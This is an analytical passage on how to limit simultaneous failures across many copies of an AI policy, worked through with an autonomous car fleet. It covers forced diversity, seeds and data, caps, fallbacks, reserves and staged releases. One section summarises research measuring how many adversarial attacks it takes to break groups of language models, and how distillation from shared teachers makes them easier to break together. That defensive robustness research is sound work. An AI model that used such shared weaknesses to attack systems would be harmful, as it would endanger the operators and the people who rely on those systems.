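*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* distinguishes two ways to make programs fail on different inputs: natural diversity, where separate teams work as they like, and *forced diversity*, where a higher authority requires them to work differently. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended Eckhardt and Lee's model of joint failure to forced diversity. The covariance between two different policies' failure probabilities can be negative if the conditions that are hard for one are easy for the other, which is impossible for copies of one policy. Forced diversity can therefore, in theory, make joint failure less likely than if the policies failed independently, as Littlewood showed in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*.

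In the split fleet, for example, a car from one half and a car from the other never fail together if we count only blackouts and floods. If their failures were independent, both would fail with probability 0.00004 × 0.00005, or 2 in a billion.

Littlewood and Miller found an optimal way to divide differences among versions for certain systems that work as long as any one version does. For systems that need two of three versions to work, they found no simple rule that doesn't depend on conditions nobody can verify in practice. A fleet that can tolerate up to 599 failures is even more complicated, so an operator shouldn't expect a general formula for the best mix of policies.

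*Modeling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports clear evidence that diversity improves reliability, but also that there is no agreement on how much and that any particular system is very hard to evaluate. Certifying a mixed fleet therefore requires measuring how often its different policies fail together.

### Which differences between models reduce shared errors

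The easiest way to get a second policy is to train the same system again with a new random seed. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses when this helps by studying how often several models trained on one dataset are all wrong about the same case. New seeds help if the errors come from randomness in the training run, but not if they come from a gap in the data, because every run has the same gap.

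If a condition makes up a fraction p of cases and the developer collects 1/p examples, the chance that none of them includes the condition is about 37%. A hundred training runs on those data would not lower that chance, but collecting three times as much data would lower it to 5%. Cohen and colleagues prove that for some problems, the developer must multiply the amount of data by a factor that grows with log(1/γ) to ensure a probability below γ that all models fail.

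They also prove a guarantee for new seeds. It requires a training method that, when the seed stays fixed, gives the same answer to a case on two fresh datasets with probability at least 1 − ρ. Let a single run be wrong about the case with probability q below 1/2. Then, for all but a fraction √ρ of possible datasets, k runs are all wrong with probability at most

(2q + √ρ)^k.

With q = 0.05 and ρ = 0.0001, three runs are all wrong with probability at most 0.13%. But the guarantee doesn't cover up to 1% of datasets, and adding runs doesn't reduce that share. Such training methods also need a lot of data. Cohen and colleagues think training each model on its own part of the data is more practical in most cases.

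That advice assumes that the examples are independent. If a developer randomly divides the driving records of one city, both halves contain the same blackouts, so the two policies learn from the same few events. Dividing the records by city or by year would come closer to meeting the theorem's assumption, but each policy would have less experience and might fail more often.

Larger differences between models seem to help more than new seeds. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) measures how many distinct attacks it takes to make a given share of a group of models fail. If one attack breaks them all, the group is a monoculture for security purposes.

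One experiment compared three groups of models that recognize handwritten digits. The models in the first group differed only in their starting weights. Those in the second also differed in training settings and data selection, and those in the third differed in architecture as well. The third group needed substantially more attacks than the others. It was also the most accurate, at 99.2% compared with 98.0% and 98.3%, so diversity didn't require less accurate models here. Some architectures suit images better than others, so an operator can't count on the same result elsewhere.

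Training models on a shared teacher's outputs had the opposite effect. Developers often train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a practice called *distillation*. When 20 of the varied digit models learned from one teacher's labels, it took fewer attacks to break most of them, although each model alone was about as hard to attack as before.

The researchers then fine-tuned language models on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 and afterwards on those of Claude Opus 4.6. They estimated the average number of attacks needed to break every model in each group:

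| Group | Original | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus 4.6 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models from two families | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Eight models from five developers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

These figures are upper estimates, because the search may miss an attack that breaks more models at once. In a further test on ten small language models, the group's resistance fell by 15% and that of single models by about 5%, so greater similarity doesn't account for all of the group's drop. The evidence applies most directly to sabotage, in which an attacker searches for a common weakness, and less directly to hazards such as floods. Still, an operator who buys models from several vendors should ask which other models' outputs each one was trained on. Such training may also help explain why a second vendor brought no consistent benefit beyond a second model in the experiment with pairs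 of agents.

Models that give different answers to open questions may still make the same mistakes. Tieman and Markou found that pairs of models whose answers were most alike in meaning had almost the same excess of shared errors as pairs whose answers were least alike. Differences in textual structure, their main measure, predicted shared errors better, but only weakly, with a rank correlation of −0.22 after adjustment for accuracy and meaning. They didn't test whether choosing dissimilar models makes a system more reliable. A more direct test for a fleet is to run each candidate model in simulated blackouts and floods and count how many copies fail.

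### Let each copy randomize

Copies of one policy can also differ by chance. If each car decides at random whether to take a precaution, fewer cars fail in the condition that the precaution guards against. This lowers the failure probability and the dependence between cars, but its drawbacks are almost as large as those of the precaution itself.

The blackout precaution costs 8 per car each day. To keep a blackout from stopping 600 of the 10,000 cars, the operator could have each car omit the precaution with probability 5%. A blackout would then stop about 500 cars, give or take 22, and the average daily saving per car would be 0.4, down from 8 if every car omitted the precaution. Permanently assigning 500 cars to go without it would have the same result. The main advantage of random assignment is that the operator doesn't have a fixed group of worse cars.

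Randomization fails if the draws aren't independent. Copies that start from the same random seed, or take their seed from a synchronized clock, all make the same choice. Randomization also fails if every available choice is bad under the same condition.

Random delays are an easy way to prevent some simultaneous failures. After a network outage, thousands of copies may try to reconnect at the same second and overload the server again. Having each copy wait a random time before reconnecting spreads out the requests so the server can handle them. Random delays don't help cars that have already stopped and need a person's help, because a car that delays its request waits in the road just as long.

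### Cap the number of copies in one place

Capping the number of copies in each region limits how many a local condition can affect. If a blackout may stop up to 40% of cars, as in the earlier test, an operator who wants fewer than 600 to stop in one city could cap the fleet there at about 1,400.

A cap doesn't require a second policy, and it works against local conditions that nobody has listed. Unlisted conditions made up more than half of η in the certificate for the whole fleet. However, the operator loses business where demand is highest. Spreading the same number of cars over more cities also makes mass stoppages more frequent, as with the ten groups, so the cap has to be low enough for a city to cope with one.

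A cap also doesn't protect against conditions that can affect cars in every city at once, such as a faulty map update or a lost connection to the company's servers. The operator needs separate limits for those, for instance on how many cars receive one update at a time or depend on one server. Capping each operator separately can also allow too many cars to fail together when several operators use the same model. If three companies each run 1,400 cars with that model in one city, a blackout could stop 1,680 of the 4,200.

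For AI systems that don't occupy a physical space, the cap could apply to a task. A hospital group could let copies of one model handle records at no more than a few of its hospitals, so that a mistake the copies share wouldn't affect the other hospitals.

### Add a fallback that fails for other reasons

A fallback is a simpler system that takes over when the policy can't handle a situation. In a car, it could pull over to the kerb using only the car's own sensors. The journey ends early, but a parked car does less harm than one stopped in a junction. If a blackout makes the policy fail in 3,000 cars and the fallback works in 90% of them, 300 cars block the road instead of 3,000.

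The fallback should not share causes of failure with the policy it backs up. If it relies on the mobile network, the blackout may disable it as well. Everyday use won't reveal this. On days without a blackout, the fleet needs its fallback about 0.4 times a day, or 146 times a year. If the fallback works all 146 times, the operator can claim with 95% confidence that it fails in at most 2% of such cases. It could still fail in all 3,000 cars during the first blackout. To estimate its failure probability, the operator needs to test it separately under each important shared condition.

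A system that only steers to the kerb handles fewer situations than the full policy, so a developer has a better chance of proving a conditional bound for it. The drawbacks are extra hardware, another system to maintain and interrupted journeys.

Switching to the fallback can itself cause a common-mode failure. If a false alarm reaches every car, they all abandon their journeys at once. By one account, a precautionary rule of this kind stopped the cars in Wuhan.

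### Keep reserve capacity

Reserve capacity reduces the harm from failures but not their number. To raise the threshold in the battery example from 600 cars to 3,000, the operator would need enough staff to clear 50 cars a minute, or batteries that last five hours. The extra staff would have nothing to do on most days, since the fleet averages less than one failure a day.

Sharing the reserve makes it much cheaper. Suppose 1,000 cars drive in each of ten cities, and a blackout in one city stops 300 of its cars. With separate teams, each city would need one that could clear five cars a minute. A single shared team of that size would be enough unless two cities lost power on the same day. If each city has a blackout on 2 days in 10,000, independently of the others, two will lose power on the same day about once in 1,500 years.

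But sharing also makes the cities depend on one team. Wagner notes that the analysis of bank portfolios extends to insurance between banks, and shared support has the same weakness. It handles trouble in one city well, but an outage at the support centre leaves all ten cities without help. The reserve can also fail because of the same emergency that makes it necessary. Tow trucks get stuck in the same traffic, and staff in a city without power may be unable to work. A drill should therefore test the reserve with the phone lines and roads as they would be in a blackout.

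### Release new versions in stages

In a staged release, the operator installs a new version on a few copies first, and on the rest only if nothing goes wrong. This limits the number of copies exposed to a new defect. It also delays improvements, including urgent security fixes, and requires the operator to support two versions at once.

Staging works well for defects that show quickly. Suppose a new version makes each car fail with probability 1% a day, a hundred times the risk allowance. If 100 cars run it for a week, they will have about seven failures on average, compared with 0.07 for a version within the allowance. The chance of no failures is less than 1 in 1,000. The operator can withdraw the version after a few failures, whereas a full release would have caused about 100 a day.

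Staging provides almost no protection against failures caused by rare external conditions. If blackouts occur on 2 days in 10,000, a 30-day trial has a 99.4% chance of ending without one. A version that fails in every blackout would then pass and go to the whole fleet. However many cars took part, a trial in one city would have to last about 15,000 days, or 41 years, to have a 95% chance of including a blackout.

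Spreading the trial over ten cities with independent blackouts raises the chance of seeing a blackout within 30 days from 0.6% to about 6%. That chance is still low, and the wider trial exposes ten cities instead of one to any problems with the new version. It is better to simulate blackouts during the trial. To find defects that appear on a certain date, the operator can run some test copies with their clocks set ahead.

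An operator can also make staging permanent by always keeping part of the fleet on the previous version. A defect that the latest update introduced then can't stop every car, even if it stays hidden for years. A defect that both versions share can still stop every car, and the older version keeps any weakness that the update was meant to fix.

### Choose according to the harm curve

The four fleets in the first table illustrate how the choice depends on harm. Ignore isolated failures, and let H be the harm when all 10,000 cars stop, in the same units as the savings. The operator then wants the highest value of daily savings minus expected harm. The best fleet depends on both H and how harmful it is when only 5,000 cars stop:

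| Harm when 5,000 cars stop | Omit blackout and flood | Split the fleet | Omit blackout and sensor | Omit pedestrian only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | H below 440 million | H above 440 million | never | never |
| H/4, as in a queue | H below 590 million | 590 million to 2.7 billion | never | H above 2.7 billion |
| H, as beyond a threshold | H below 600 million | never | 600 million to 1.75 billion | H above 1.75 billion |

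Splitting the fleet is worth its cost only if halving the number of cars that stop greatly reduces the harm. If 5,000 stopped cars are as bad as 10,000, the operator should instead remove shared weaknesses one at a time, starting with the precaution that costs least per unit of probability removed. This is the flood precaution, which costs 3 per car when the sensor precaution replaces it.

By the same reasoning, if the first failure does most of the harm, as with a leaked secret, the operator should prioritize lowering the failure probability by using the single best policy and a good fallback. The operator should not add policies for diversity, because they would only create more ways to leak the secret.

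If harm grows with the square of the number of copies that fail together, every reduction in that number helps. Shared reserve capacity and fallbacks usually come first, because one investment works in many conditions. Caps and separate policies come next, as long as the reduction in waiting is worth the lost savings.

If there is a threshold k*, the priority is to keep the size of every group of copies that one condition can stop well below k*. Caps come first because they also cover local conditions that nobody has listed. Fallbacks tested in the relevant conditions come next, then forced differences between policies. Reserve capacity can raise the threshold. If these measures can't bring the groups below k*, splitting the fleet further may only make disasters more frequent, and guarding all copies against the shared condition is better.

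If nobody could recover from k* failures, the operator should assume that some unlisted condition will eventually stop every copy exposed to it. The limit then has to apply to all copies that share a policy, an update channel or a support system, whichever region they work in. If the operator can't separate those copies, it should keep fewer than k* of them in service.
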